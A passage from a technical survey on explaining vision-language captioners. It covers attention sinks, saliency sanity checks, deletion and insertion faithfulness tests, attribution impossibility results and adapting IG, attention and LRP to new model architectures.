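| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% | 0% → 72% | 0.71 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12% | 28% → 23% | 0.68 → 0.61 |
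| InternVL3.5-2B | 8% | 60% → 59% | 0.64 → 0.61 |
| InternVL3-8B | 2% | 59%, almost no edits | 0.70 → 0.71 |

In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four of some 3,300 visual tokens are attention sinks, which together receive 66% of the attention within the image. In InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, the sinks receive 2% and 24%. These two models share a vision encoder but use different language models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, so the sinks seem to come mainly from the language model.

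Zhang and colleagues traced the cause to the keys, the vectors that queries are compared with. The key of a visual sink points in almost the same direction as the key of the text sink, which is usually the first token. When they gave eight random visual tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received at least 91% of the attention within the image. To remove a sink, they shifted the part of its key along this direction to the median for the image and left the queries and values unchanged.

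After this edit, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the same answer as before to 99% of the questions. Most of the attention that had gone to the visual sinks moved to the text sink. The object gained none of it, and became the most-attended spot only because the sinks no longer received more attention.

The sinks mattered so little because their value vectors were less than a tenth of the typical size for the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they took 70% of the in-image attention, averaged over heads, but their contribution was only 11% the size of the layer's attention output.

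Gemma-4 is an exception. In most of its layers, tokens can attend only to nearby tokens, so the question can't attend to the text sink. A few visual tokens take most of the in-image attention in those layers and have values of ordinary size. Their combined contribution is about as large as the layer's whole output, so the model uses these sinks. Editing the sinks' keys changed 15% of Gemma-4-12B's answers but hardly changed the map.

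A large contribution still doesn't show that the content of those patches matters. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image until these layers could reach the whole prompt, the image's share of their attention fell from 51–60% to 14–19%. Much of the attention had apparently gone to the image because part of the prompt was out of reach, though the smaller image was also coarser.

Deleting a map's brightest points to clean it worked less well than the key edit for Qwen3-VL-8B. It put the most-attended token in the box on 20% of images, compared with 45% for the key edit in the same test. For InternVL3-8B, deletion made the map worse, because 85% of the tokens above the cut-off were on the object itself. The key edit also caused a problem in Qwen3-VL-2B, where it created a new sink in an early layer, which explains most of the drop in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the edited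 model only to compute the map and the unedited one to write the answer.

A simpler check is to compare maps for different prompts or words. A spot that is equally bright for "dog", "on" and "sofa" is probably a sink. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the question with a generic prompt, the set of sinks stayed almost the same. These measurements cover attention from the words of a question, and the shares may differ for the words of a caption.

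### Sharp attention and correct answers

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a map with one tight bright spot is a sign that the model answered correctly, as people often assume. They used LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, three older models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For each layer, they averaged the attention over heads and answer tokens, then measured how many separate clusters it formed and how evenly it was spread.

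Neither the number of clusters nor the spread predicted whether the answer was correct. Over 3,090 examples, their correlations with correctness were 0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012, respectively. However, masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma. Some of that drop may come from losing 30% of the picture, regardless of which patches are masked.

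Both measures capture the shape of the attention but not its location. A tight cluster on the dog scores the same as one on an empty corner, so attention to the *right* object could still correlate with correct answers. Sinks could also have weakened the correlation, since they make a map look sharp whether or not the answer is correct. The attention weights did contain some information. A classifier trained on the weights of all 32 layers of one model reached 0.725 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but one trained on a single hidden state reached 0.956.

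*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same correlations, confidence intervals and masking results as the first paper, for the same three models and the same number of examples. All seven of the first paper's authors also co-wrote the second. The two papers describe one set of experiments, so the second doesn't count as a replication.

### What a careful reader may conclude

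Suppose a map for "sofa" comes from one named head and layer and is brightest on the dog. The map records exactly how that head distributed its attention weight before the model produced the word, so the reader can conclude that the head drew mostly on the vectors at the dog's position. But those vectors may also carry information about the sofa, and the head may have had little effect on the word.

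The conclusion is stronger if the bright spot moves when the word changes, which makes an attention sink unlikely, and if the spot remains after weighting the attention by gradients. It is also stronger if the person who made the map chose the layers and heads in advance or shows maps for several choices. An average over all heads and layers, reported without further detail, is very weak evidence.

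Dark regions need the same caution, because a single map can't show that a region had little effect on the caption. Another layer may have used the region, or its information may have travelled through a neighbouring patch. In a model that reads visual tokens, information from the image can reach the words only through attention, so if no head in any layer passes on a noticeable contribution from a region, that region had little direct effect on the caption.

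None of this shows that the captioner wrote "sofa" *because* of the dog. Testing that means hiding the dog.

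## Checking whether a map is faithful

A map is faithful if it matches what the model's output depends on, whether or not it looks right to a person. Nobody has a set of correct maps to compare with, so researchers rely on indirect checks. It makes sense to run the checks that catch a faulty calculation before the ones that alter the photograph.

### Adding up the scores

The first check for Integrated Gradients (IG) is completeness, which means that the attributions should add up to the difference in score between the photograph and the baseline. Regional totals should add up to the same difference if the regions cover the whole image without overlapping.

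A correct total doesn't show that the right regions got the credit, and attention maps have no such total to check.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and recomputed the maps. They randomised the layers cumulatively, from output to input, and one at a time. A map that hardly changes after this can't be showing what the network learned. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels and compared the maps with those of normally trained networks. This test requires training another model, so it is rarely practical for a large captioner.

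Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, but guided backpropagation maps barely changed, whichever layers had random weights. The 2022 captioning study by Cornia and colleagues used guided backpropagation as one of its three methods, so the GroundingScores from that method deserve less weight.

The result for IG depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of the absolute scores changed little. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The factor (x − x′) in the formula explains the visible outline, since it depends on the image and the baseline but not on the weights. With a black baseline and a bright bird on a black background, even random gradients produce a speckled map in the shape of the bird.

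Other similarity measures can mislead too. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) ran the test on an image classifier whose built-in map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after randomisation, yet the top 10% of patches before and after overlapped by only about 11%, close to the 10% expected by chance. IG changed the most of the methods tested, with a cosine similarity of 0.628. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) measures change as one minus the absolute correlation between the two maps, so a map whose signs all flip has a correlation of −1 and counts as unchanged. For captions, the signed rank correlation over many patches or segments is a safer choice, along with the overlap of the top regions.

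One can run the test on a captioner by feeding it "a dog on a" with teacher forcing, so that "sofa" still has a score, and randomising the layers from the output backwards. An attention map from layer 15 will not change until the randomisation reaches layer 15, because later layers don't affect it. The map accurately records the attention in that layer but leaves out everything the model does afterwards.

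Sarpong and Commey point out that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, and even a failure is open to dispute. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. A likely reason is that when a photograph has one central object, trained and random networks both respond to it. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) also mentions known shortcomings of randomising from the top down, and uses the test only to supplement others.

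### Changing the word

The next check is to change the word while keeping the photograph and the model fixed. In the running example, the dog region ranks first for "dog" with 3.0, and the sofa region ranks first for "sofa" with 2.2, so the map passes. Attention rollout always fails this check when the preceding words are the same.

The word being explained doesn't have to come from the caption. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how a word's probability changes. They used it to explain "horse" and "carriage" in a caption of a street scene, and then made a map for "white" as an arbitrary next word.

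Different words can correctly have similar maps. In "a brown dog", both "brown" and "dog" should depend on the dog, so it is better to compare words for separate objects, such as "dog" and "sofa". If their maps are still similar, the captioner may in fact use one region for both words. Hiding that region would help show whether it does.

### Deleting and restoring regions

Petsiuk and colleagues also introduced the deletion and insertion scores that most later studies use. To get a deletion score, one removes regions in the order of their ranking on the map, records the probability of the word after each step, and computes the area under the resulting curve. A small area is good because it means the probability fell early.

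Suppose the dog, the sofa and the background each cover a third of the image, and the captioner gives "dog" a probability of 0.9.

| Order of removal | None removed | One | Two | Three | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The map's order: dog, sofa, background | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| A random order: background, sofa, dog | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.63 |

Each step covers a third of the horizontal axis, so the area is a third of the sum of the steps' average heights. This gives (0.65 + 0.3 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.37 for the map's order and (0.85 + 0.7 + 0.35) / 3 = 0.63 for the random order.

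Insertion starts with every region removed and restores them in the map's order. A larger area under the curve is better. The dog alone gives 0.6, the dog and the sofa give 0.8, and the full image gives 0.9, for an area of 0.63. The random removal order gave the same scores in reverse, because restoring the dog first produces the same pictures as removing it last.

The deletion and insertion scores differ more when they use different fills. Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted regions to a constant colour, because a good classifier can often identify what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred image, because restoring an oval piece of the photograph on a plain canvas might make the classifier predict a balloon.

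A deletion area means little by itself. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets an area of 0.27 as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before a classifier no longer recognises an albatross. This works if the curve starts near 1 and drops abruptly. But a word whose curve starts at 0.3 and never falls has an area of 0.3, which looks better than the 0.37 above. It is safer to compare the area for the map's order with the average area for many random orders, using the same word.

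The caption's words should stay fixed during the test. Yuan and colleagues do this for longer answers from vision-language models. They blur the image regions that correspond to the selected visual tokens and run the altered image through the encoder again, because deleting a visual token after encoding would leave some of its information in neighbouring tokens. They remove the tokens in at most 20 groups, so an image with a thousand tokens doesn't require a thousand steps. However, they rank tokens by absolute attribution, so a region that lowers the word's probability could be removed first, which would make the curve rise. For a signed map of one word, it is better to start with the highest positive score.

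A quicker version deletes only the top-ranked region and compares the effect with that of deleting a random region of equal size. Hiding almost any large part of a photograph changes a model's output somewhat, so without this comparison a drop in probability is weak evidence that the map is faithful.

### Two tests on current models

*AnswerMap* (2026) reports a deletion test with this kind of control on Qwen3-VL-4B and three other models, and a test of whether maps agree with the model's pointing. The paper also proposes a new map, made by showing the model one strip of the image at a time and asking whether the strip contains what the question is about.

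The deletion test used questions that the model had answered correctly. It divided each image into an 8 by 8 grid, painted the map's 8 highest-scoring cells grey, and ran the model on the question again. It measured the share of answers that changed. TextVQA answers are usually text in the picture, such as a word on a sign, while GQA questions are about objects and their relations.

In the agreement test, the model had to give the coordinates of an object described in words. The score was the probability that the map ranks the cell containing that point above a random cell, so chance is 0.5. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-4B.

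| Map | Answers changed, TextVQA (%) | Answers changed, GQA (%) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 | 0.824 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 | 0.649 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 36.8 | 17.1 | 0.656 |
| Token activation maps | 33.2 | 8.8 | 0.693 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 | 0.380 |
| Attention rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 | 0.457 |
| Random | 8.2 | 4.5 | 0.486 |

Occlusion greys out one cell at a time and measures the effect. Gradient-weighted relevance is the method of Chefer and colleagues. Token activation maps relate the model's internal state at each image position to a generated word.

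On TextVQA, deleting the region picked by attention changed more than twice as many answers as deleting a random one. On GQA it changed fewer, as would be expected if much of the attention goes to attention sinks. The "best" layer was chosen for its agreement with the model's pointing on 200 examples. This choice favours attention in the agreement test, but another layer might have done better in the deletion test.

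AnswerMap's lead over occlusion is less secure. It was 4.6 points on TextVQA for this model but less than 1 point for each of the other three. With about 400 questions, 1 point is about four answers. The two methods seem about equally good at finding regions that matter, although AnswerMap needs 16 runs of the model and occlusion needs 65. Blurring the region instead of greying it changed no TextVQA rate by more than 1.3 points.

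Two further controls replaced the image that AnswerMap used but kept the model's point the same. Agreement was exactly 0.5 with a blank image and 0.475 with a photograph from another example. The question alone gave no better than chance agreement, so the location on the map came from the image.

The paper also reports tests with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. When the model correctly said "yes", deleting a random region changed 1.4% of its answers, and deleting the map's region changed 41.0%. When the model hallucinated the object, random deletion changed 11.2% and deleting the map's region changed 69.5%. If random deletion also affects hallucinated words in captions more than correct ones, the random control matters most for the words people most want to check.

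All of these results come from question answering. A TextVQA answer often depends on one small area, and greying that area removes the only evidence. In a caption, the model may still write "sofa" after the sofa is greyed, because the dog and the words "a dog on a" still suggest it. 53% would therefore be a poor estimate of how many caption words change, and the GQA rates are probably a closer guide.

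The procedure carries over well to captions. One can hold the caption fixed, grey out the map's top region or a random region of the same size, and compare how far the word's log-probability falls in each case, repeating this for several random regions. This is more sensitive than counting changed answers. Raw attention probably performs poorly on captions too, because attention sinks stay in much the same places when the prompt changes. The closely matched methods may rank differently.

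The agreement test is less suitable for captions. A captioner that wrote "sofa" because of the dog may still point to the sofa correctly when asked where it is. A faithful map would highlight the dog and therefore get a low score.

### Hitting the named object

The pointing game checks whether the highest point on the map falls inside a box people have drawn around the named object. The score is the share of cases in which it does. This is easy to compute for nouns in captions, but the score needs a comparison with chance, because if a sofa's box fills 60% of the picture, a random point will fall inside it 60% of the time.

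The centre of the image is often a better guess than a random point. On one of the *AnswerMap* datasets, the centre fell inside the described object 40.5% of the time, compared with 24.8% for a random point. The average position of the best-layer attention scored 40.0%, no better than the centre.

Even a score well above chance shows only that the map is plausible. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car by the road beneath it. For that classifier, a map that correctly highlights the road counts as a miss.

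Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tried to solve this problem by keeping only cases where the box demonstrably mattered to the model. They asked six open models whether an X-ray showed evidence of a particular finding. A case stayed in the test set if it met three conditions:

1. The model answered correctly.
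2. The answer changed when an image editor removed the finding from the area that experts had marked.
3. The answer stayed the same when the editor altered the rest of the image.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 24.7% of the direct yes-or-no answers right, but only 2.3% met all three conditions, or about one in eleven of the correct answers. Some of the others may have failed because the edit was poor or because the model also used evidence elsewhere. Still, an expert's box doesn't reliably show what a model used.

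Xiong and colleagues then tested 11 existing methods and one of their own, MedFocus, on the 1,880 direct-answer cases that remained. They turned each map into boxes by keeping only the scores above a cut-off, and measured overlap as the area shared with the expert's boxes divided by the total area covered by either set of boxes. The table gives the average overlap with one cut-off for all maps, and with a cut-off tuned for each method and model on separate images.

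| Method | Fixed cut-off (%) | Tuned cut-off (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attention head | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| IG | 13.2 | 26.4 |
| Occlusion | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| MedFocus | 37.9 | Not needed |

With the fixed cut-off, occlusion is well ahead of IG. Tuning removes the difference, so the fixed cut-off accounted for most of it.

After tuning, IG, occlusion and attention had about the same overlap as a method that seems to have drawn boxes around nearly the whole image. That method, a gradient-weighted form of attention tested in the same study, covered almost 100% of the marked areas, and its overlap equalled its precision. Its overlap averages about 26% when weighted by the number of cases in each dataset. This comparison supports the study's conclusion that none of the existing methods reliably finds the evidence.

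MedFocus hides named parts of the anatomy, such as the left lung, and selects the part whose removal most lowers the answer's log-probability. It had some advantage, because the test cases had already passed a filter based on removing evidence and a chest X-ray has a short list of standard regions. But it also passed a matched-control test, in which the original answer's average probability was 0.22 with the selected region hidden and 0.57 with a region of the same size hidden elsewhere.

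The study covers only correct yes-or-no answers about X-rays. Full radiology reports would be closer to captions, but Xiong and colleagues note that checking them would require new tools.

### How deletion tests can mislead

A photograph with a grey rectangle in it is unlike most of a captioner's training images, so the model's output may partly depend on the rectangle itself. The rectangle might also resemble an object, such as a grey cushion, which would keep the probability of "sofa" high.

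*AnswerMap* shows how hard it can be to interpret a changed answer. The model gave some correct answers even when the whole image was missing, so it didn't need the image for them. Yet greying only the map's region changed 22.0% of these answers. Greying random regions changed 2.4%, so the grey paint alone doesn't explain the effect. Perhaps the rest of the picture suggested a different answer once the map's region was gone. If so, the region kept the rest of the picture from misleading the model, rather than supplying the answer.

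More realistic fills have their own problems. An image editor that removes a sofa may paint in an armchair. In the X-ray study, replacing regions with healthy-looking tissue located the evidence less well than black boxes did (32.3% overlap compared with 37.9%). Repeating a deletion test with two fills takes little extra effort and shows whether the result depends on the choice of fill.

Deletion can also miss a region's effect when another region is enough on its own. In the earlier example, either the armrest or the cushions were enough for a full "sofa" score, so deleting only the armrest doesn't change the score. Insertion reveals its effect, because restoring only the armrest gives the full score. Both tests are therefore worth running before concluding that a region had no effect.

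A different problem arises when a method searches for the regions that score best on the test itself. EAGLE, by Chen and colleagues, searches for an order of regions this way. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improves such searches by giving them a better starting set of regions. In one example, this raised the insertion area from 0.772 to 0.889 for the same model, image and answer.

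The new order restores the answer's probability better, which is useful if that is the goal. But a search can also raise the insertion score by exploiting the model's odd reactions to partly hidden images. A fairer comparison would test these methods with a fill and a division into regions that the search didn't use.

### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some questions about a model can't be answered reliably from attributions such as IG's, however accurately they are calculated. The theorems cover every method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity, including IG and SHAP. This form of linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score its own function would give it.

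Suppose an image has a single pixel with a brightness of 0.8, and the baseline is black. In model A, the score is half the brightness, so it rises from 0 to 0.4. In model B, the score rises from 0 to 0.6 at a brightness of 0.6, then falls to 0.4 at 0.8. Completeness gives the pixel an attribution of 0.4 in both models, but making it slightly brighter raises the score in model A and lowers it in model B.

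The main theorem generalises this example. Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has near the actual input, such as rising or falling. Let specificity be the guaranteed chance of a correct decision when the first behaviour is true, and sensitivity the guaranteed chance when the second is true. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule based only on the attribution can guarantee anything better than guessing.

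The theorem has two main conditions. First, the baseline must lie outside the range of input values being asked about, as a black baseline usually does when the question is about small changes. Second, the set of possible models must include ones that combine any given behaviour near the input with many different behaviours further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

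These guarantees are about the set of models as a whole, so IG could still do better than guessing for a particular captioner. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested IG, SHAP and simpler gradient methods on three image datasets. All were close to guessing at predicting how a classifier would respond to changes in single pixels. The experiments used small images and 20 integration steps, and they did not test totals over regions.

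The usual question about a caption, such as what happens when the whole dog is greyed out, also falls outside the theorem's first condition, because the dog's pixels move all the way to a grey baseline. But IG doesn't reliably measure that effect either. In the armrest example, it gives each part 0.5, although removing either one alone changes nothing.

Bilodeau and colleagues don't conclude that explanation is hopeless. They recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model on the inputs that settle it. For example, one might want to know whether changing a pixel by up to 5% can change the output by at least 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, their formula for random trials gives a detection rate of

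1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01 / 0.05)ⁿ

after n trials, with no false alarms. Five trials detect such a pixel at least 92% of the time. The cost grows quickly when the pixels vary together, and for ten of them Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 trials for a rate above 90%.

Questions about a caption often take much less computation to test, because they concern a few regions and one kind of change. Testing whether greying the dog lowers the probability of "sofa" more than greying an equal area elsewhere takes one run with the original photograph, one with the dog greyed, and perhaps twenty with random regions of the same size greyed.

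## Moving a method to a different model

Greying out the dog works as the same test on any captioner that accepts a fixed caption and returns probabilities. Integrated Gradients (IG) and attention maps need more from the model than probabilities, and Cafagna and colleagues argue that people must therefore re-adapt them to each new system. This is a more serious problem if a new design requires a new method than if it only requires rewriting some code.

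### What the methods take for granted

The table lists what common methods need from a captioner, with designs that don't provide it.

| What the method needs | Methods that need it | A design that lacks it | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unbroken chain of gradients back to the pixels | IG on pixels, saliency | A detector that extracts box features in advance | Attribute to the box features, or attach the detector and fix its boxes |
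| Attention matrices that the software returns | Attention maps, rollout, the method of Chefer and colleagues | Fused attention code, which never stores the full matrix | Switch to slower code |
| Visual tokens that each stand for one place | Attention maps, IG on visual tokens | A connector that gathers information with learned queries | Attribute to the pixels or the encoder's patches |
| One grid of tokens at one resolution | Attention maps, IG on visual tokens | Tiling, or merging of neighbouring tokens | Record where each token came from |
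| One encoder | Methods that combine an encoder's layers | Cambrian, which has four encoders | Attribute to the photograph that all the encoders share |
| Attention that can reach every position | Attention maps, rollout | Sliding-window attention | Mark what each position can reach, or use gradients |

IG on pixels needs only the first item, so its formula stays the same for the other designs. Attention weights are harder to interpret in BLIP-2, a successor to BLIP, which gives its language model 32 vectors, each gathered from the whole image by a learned query. An attention weight of 0.5 on the seventh vector therefore doesn't correspond to any particular place in the photograph. One could multiply it by the connector's own attention weights, but this is a small version of attention rollout and has the same weaknesses. Gradients, however, pass through the connector to the pixels without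 special treatment.

The first item fails for captioners like Anderson and colleagues'. Researchers often run the detector once, save the box vectors and train the captioner on the saved file, so there are no pixels to compute a gradient for. Cornia and colleagues applied IG to the box vectors instead. Alternatively, reconnecting the detector to the captioner and keeping its boxes fixed restores the gradient from the box vectors to the pixels, but leaves out any effect the pixels have on which boxes the detector picks.

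Scripts for attention maps often hard-code one model's token layout. In the forum post *Validating Attention Map Visualization for Visual Fading in LLaVA-1.5*, a user's code treats the 576 tokens after the image marker as the image, and the user asks whether the number is always 576. The number is fixed for LLaVA-1.5, which resizes every picture to one size, but not for later versions that split pictures into tiles. According to SourcePulse's *VLM-Visualizer*, a summary of an attention-drawing tool written for LLaVA-1.5, the tool needs modifications to work with newer LLaVA versions. Qwen3-VL merges image tokens, so a script that uses the encoder's grid from before the merging will put the tokens in the wrong places.

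Attention-map code still runs on a model with sliding windows, but the maps are harder to interpret. Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5-VL* notes that the model's image encoder uses window attention to speed up training and inference. In a windowed layer, a sofa patch may give the dog no weight only because the dog lies outside the patch's window. Windows in the language model can also change where attention goes, as in Gemma-4, where sinks appear in layers in which the question can't reach the start of the text.

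A method built for text-only models may need a correction when it ranks image and text tokens together. Yuan and colleagues found that applying such scores directly to models that take both images and text gave biased results. Their method first subtracts the average contribution of all image tokens from each image token's contribution, and does the same for text tokens. Someone ranking only image regions can avoid the problem by leaving the text out of the ranking.

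### From detector boxes to tiles

Suppose someone has an IG map for "sofa" from the M² Transformer, which takes detector boxes as input, and wants a comparable map from a model that tiles the image. The new model shrinks a copy of a 672 by 672 pixel photograph to a 336 by 336 overview and cuts the full-size photograph into four tiles of the same size as the overview. Its encoder turns each of these five images into a 24 by 24 grid of visual tokens, 2,880 in total. Moving the method takes seven steps.

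1. *Choose a new input.* The box vectors no longer exist. The pixels are the best replacement because both models start from them.
2. *Deal with the cropping.* The model's standard code may crop and resize with image-editing functions that gradients can't pass through. One can rewrite these functions as tensor operations, or apply IG to the five finished pictures.
3. *Replace the baseline.* A vector of zeros made sense for a box. For pixels, one can blur the photograph and then crop it. Applying the same blur filter to the five pictures separately would blur the overview twice as strongly relative to the objects in it.
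4. *Rebuild the fixed caption.* The old decoder took "a dog on a" directly. The new model needs an instruction and the image first, with "a dog on a" as the beginning of its reply. Its tokenizer may also split words that used to be whole.
5. *Run the same loop.* The code that blends, computes gradients and averages them doesn't change, but it needs more memory for 2,880 visual tokens than for 50 boxes.
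6. *Supply regions.* The new model has no boxes of its own, so the regions must come from elsewhere, such as a segmentation program or the old detector.
7. *Check the total.* Completeness should still hold.

The shortcut in the second step works because cropping and ordinary resizing are linear, apart from rounding:

crop(x′ + α(x − x′)) = crop(x′) + α(crop(x) − crop(x′))

Blending the photograph before cropping it gives the same result as blending the crops, provided all five pictures use the same α. IG can therefore start from the pictures the standard code produces. The remaining step is to add each picture's scores to the right part of the photograph.

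It is easy to make a mistake at that point. The table shows invented totals for "sofa" from the overview and the tiles.

| | Dog | Sofa | Background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Four tiles | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Both | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

A script that reads only the first picture will rank the dog above the sofa, and the map will look reasonable. The completeness check reveals the error, because the total is 1.0 instead of 3.0.

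For a fair comparison, the old captioner should also have its detector attached so that IG can attribute its captions to pixels. Otherwise the two maps differ in both the captioner and the inputs that receive attributions, a problem that also affected Cornia and colleagues' comparison of boxes and patches.

Moving an attention map takes the same work on the caption and the regions, but it requires more decisions. The layers and heads chosen for the M² Transformer have no counterparts in the new model, so new ones have to be chosen. Some of the 2,880 tokens may be attention sinks, and tiling models often add tokens that mark the end of a row and don't correspond to any place in the image. Attention maps have no completeness check, so a misplaced tile could go unnoticed.

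### Repairs for crops and several encoders

Xing and colleagues had to solve these problems for a method that searches for an explanation. It looks for a mask M, with a value between 0 (blur this pixel) and 1 (keep it), that minimises

f(I × M + B × (1 − M)) − f(I × (1 − M) + B × M) + penalties

where I is the photograph, B its blurred copy and f the score of the selected words. The first term is small if blurring the marked region removes the words' support. The second is large if that region alone, on a blurred background, brings the support back. The penalties favour a small, smooth region.

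The search needs the gradient of f with respect to every value in the mask. In LLaVA-OneVision, which reads images at several resolutions, the cropping code blocked that gradient, so Xing and colleagues replaced the code's Pillow and NumPy operations with equivalent tensor operations. For Cambrian, which sends the photograph through four encoders, they apply one mask to the photograph before encoding, so all four encoders receive the same altered picture. Neither change affects the formula, and both should work for other models with similar designs.

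They compared their method with three existing ones:

- Grad-CAM takes the feature map of one layer, weights each channel by its average gradient, adds the channels up and discards negative results.
- The method of Chefer and colleagues combines attention weights with their gradients across layers.
- IIA stands for Iterated Integrated Attributions.

*Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2023) presents IG as a special case of its own method, IIA. IG blends only the input with a baseline, while IIA can also blend the model's internal representations, nesting one layer's blend inside another's, and can add up functions other than plain gradients. For vision transformers, IIA blends the attention matrices with zero and adds up a version of rollout in which gradients multiply the attention weights. With 10 steps for the image and 10 for the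 last layer, this takes 100 combinations. IIA's scores are therefore weak evidence of how plain IG would have done, and Xing and colleagues didn't test plain IG.

The table gives the results on MMVP. Lower is better for deletion, and higher is better for insertion.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5: deletion | LLaVA-1.5: insertion | LLaVA-OneVision: deletion | LLaVA-OneVision: insertion | Cambrian: deletion | Cambrian: insertion |
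|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.679 | 0.441 | 0.341 | 0.501 | 0.416 | 0.513 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.778 | 0.418 | 0.528 | 0.589 | – | – |
| IIA | 0.401 | 0.805 | 0.576 | 0.551 | – | – |
| Xing and colleagues | 0.366 | 0.811 | 0.305 | 0.778 | 0.375 | 0.657 |

On MMVP, IIA has a much better deletion score than Grad-CAM for LLaVA-1.5 and a much worse one for LLaVA-OneVision. The same reversal appears on the other three datasets, so it is unlikely to be specific to MMVP. On insertion, IIA still beats Grad-CAM for LLaVA-OneVision on three of the four datasets, but by much less than for LLaVA-1.5. On all four datasets, the method of Chefer and colleagues has the lowest insertion score of the three existing methods for LLaVA-1.5 and the highest for LLaVA-OneVision.

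Even if a method's code runs on a new model, its maps may therefore be much better or worse than on the old one. Xing and colleagues don't explain the reversals or describe how they fitted the existing methods to the tiles, so the cause could be the model or the adaptation. Either way, anyone who moves a method should repeat the faithfulness tests on the new model.

Their own method scores best throughout, but like EAGLE, it searches for regions that do well on nearly the same tests used to score it, so its lead is little evidence of how well it transfers. A practical drawback is the search time, which was 7.4 seconds per example with one mask and 19.1 seconds with separate masks for deletion and insertion. The separate masks scored slightly better in most cases.

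Xing and colleagues write that IIA and the method of Chefer and colleagues don't apply to Cambrian because some of its encoders aren't transformers. Barkan and colleagues call IIA universal, but they wrote one version that blends feature maps for convolutional networks and another that blends attention matrices for transformers. Cambrian combines three transformers with a convolutional network, so neither version fits the whole model. Someone could perhaps design a mixed version, but that would mean changing the method rather than the code around it.

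### A rule for every kind of layer

The complaint about re-adaptation applies most to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes a word's logit backwards through the network layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it. Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues adapted LRP to two captioning models in *Explain and Improve* (2020).

The dividing rule depends on the type of layer. For fully connected and recurrent layers, they used a rule that divides relevance in proportion to each input's contribution:

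Rᵢ = R × yᵢwᵢ / (z + ε × sign(z))

Here R is the neuron's relevance, yᵢwᵢ is what input i contributed, z is the neuron's total before its activation function, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. For convolutional layers, their rule divides the relevance among the positive contributions only. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 2, with contributions of 3 from the dog and −1 from the sofa. The first rule gives the dog 3 and the sofa −1, and the second gives the dog 2 and the sofa 0.

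Attention requires another decision because its weights also depend on the image. Sun and colleagues treat the weights as fixed numbers and pass no relevance to the calculation that produced them. If the dog caused the captioner to attend to the sofa, their method credits the sofa rather than the dog. Their published algorithm for one captioner passes relevance back through the output layer, an addition, a recurrent network, the attention module, a second recurrent network and the image encoder. IG would need only the finished model's gradient.

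The experiments show some benefit. In one test, Sun and colleagues removed the three preceding words that each method ranked highest. Removing the words chosen by LRP caused the largest and most frequent drops in the probability of the word being explained. In another test, they masked the 20 highest-scoring 8-by-8-pixel squares of the image and generated a new caption. The object word disappeared more often with LRP, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM (which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation) than with attention maps. The success of guided backpropagation is a reason for caution, since its maps barely change when the model's weights are random. Maps may do well on this test partly because they pick out an object's edges.

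LRP detected hallucinated words only weakly. Sun and colleagues tried to separate 1,027 correct object words from 715 hallucinated ones using summary statistics of each map. The best LRP statistic scored 0.602, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The value of the captioner's gate, which balances image and text, scored 0.601 without any propagation. The best statistic from the attention maps scored 0.560.

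They also used LRP to improve the captioners. For each content word, they strengthened the features with positive relevance, weakened those with negative relevance, and trained the captioner on the adjusted prediction. The precision of common object words was higher than with ordinary extra training in 13 of 16 comparisons, and the largest rise was from 60.7 to 65.0. Overall caption quality stayed about the same or fell slightly. This use of LRP traces relevance back through only the last layer, so it needs just one rule and would be easy to move to another captioner.

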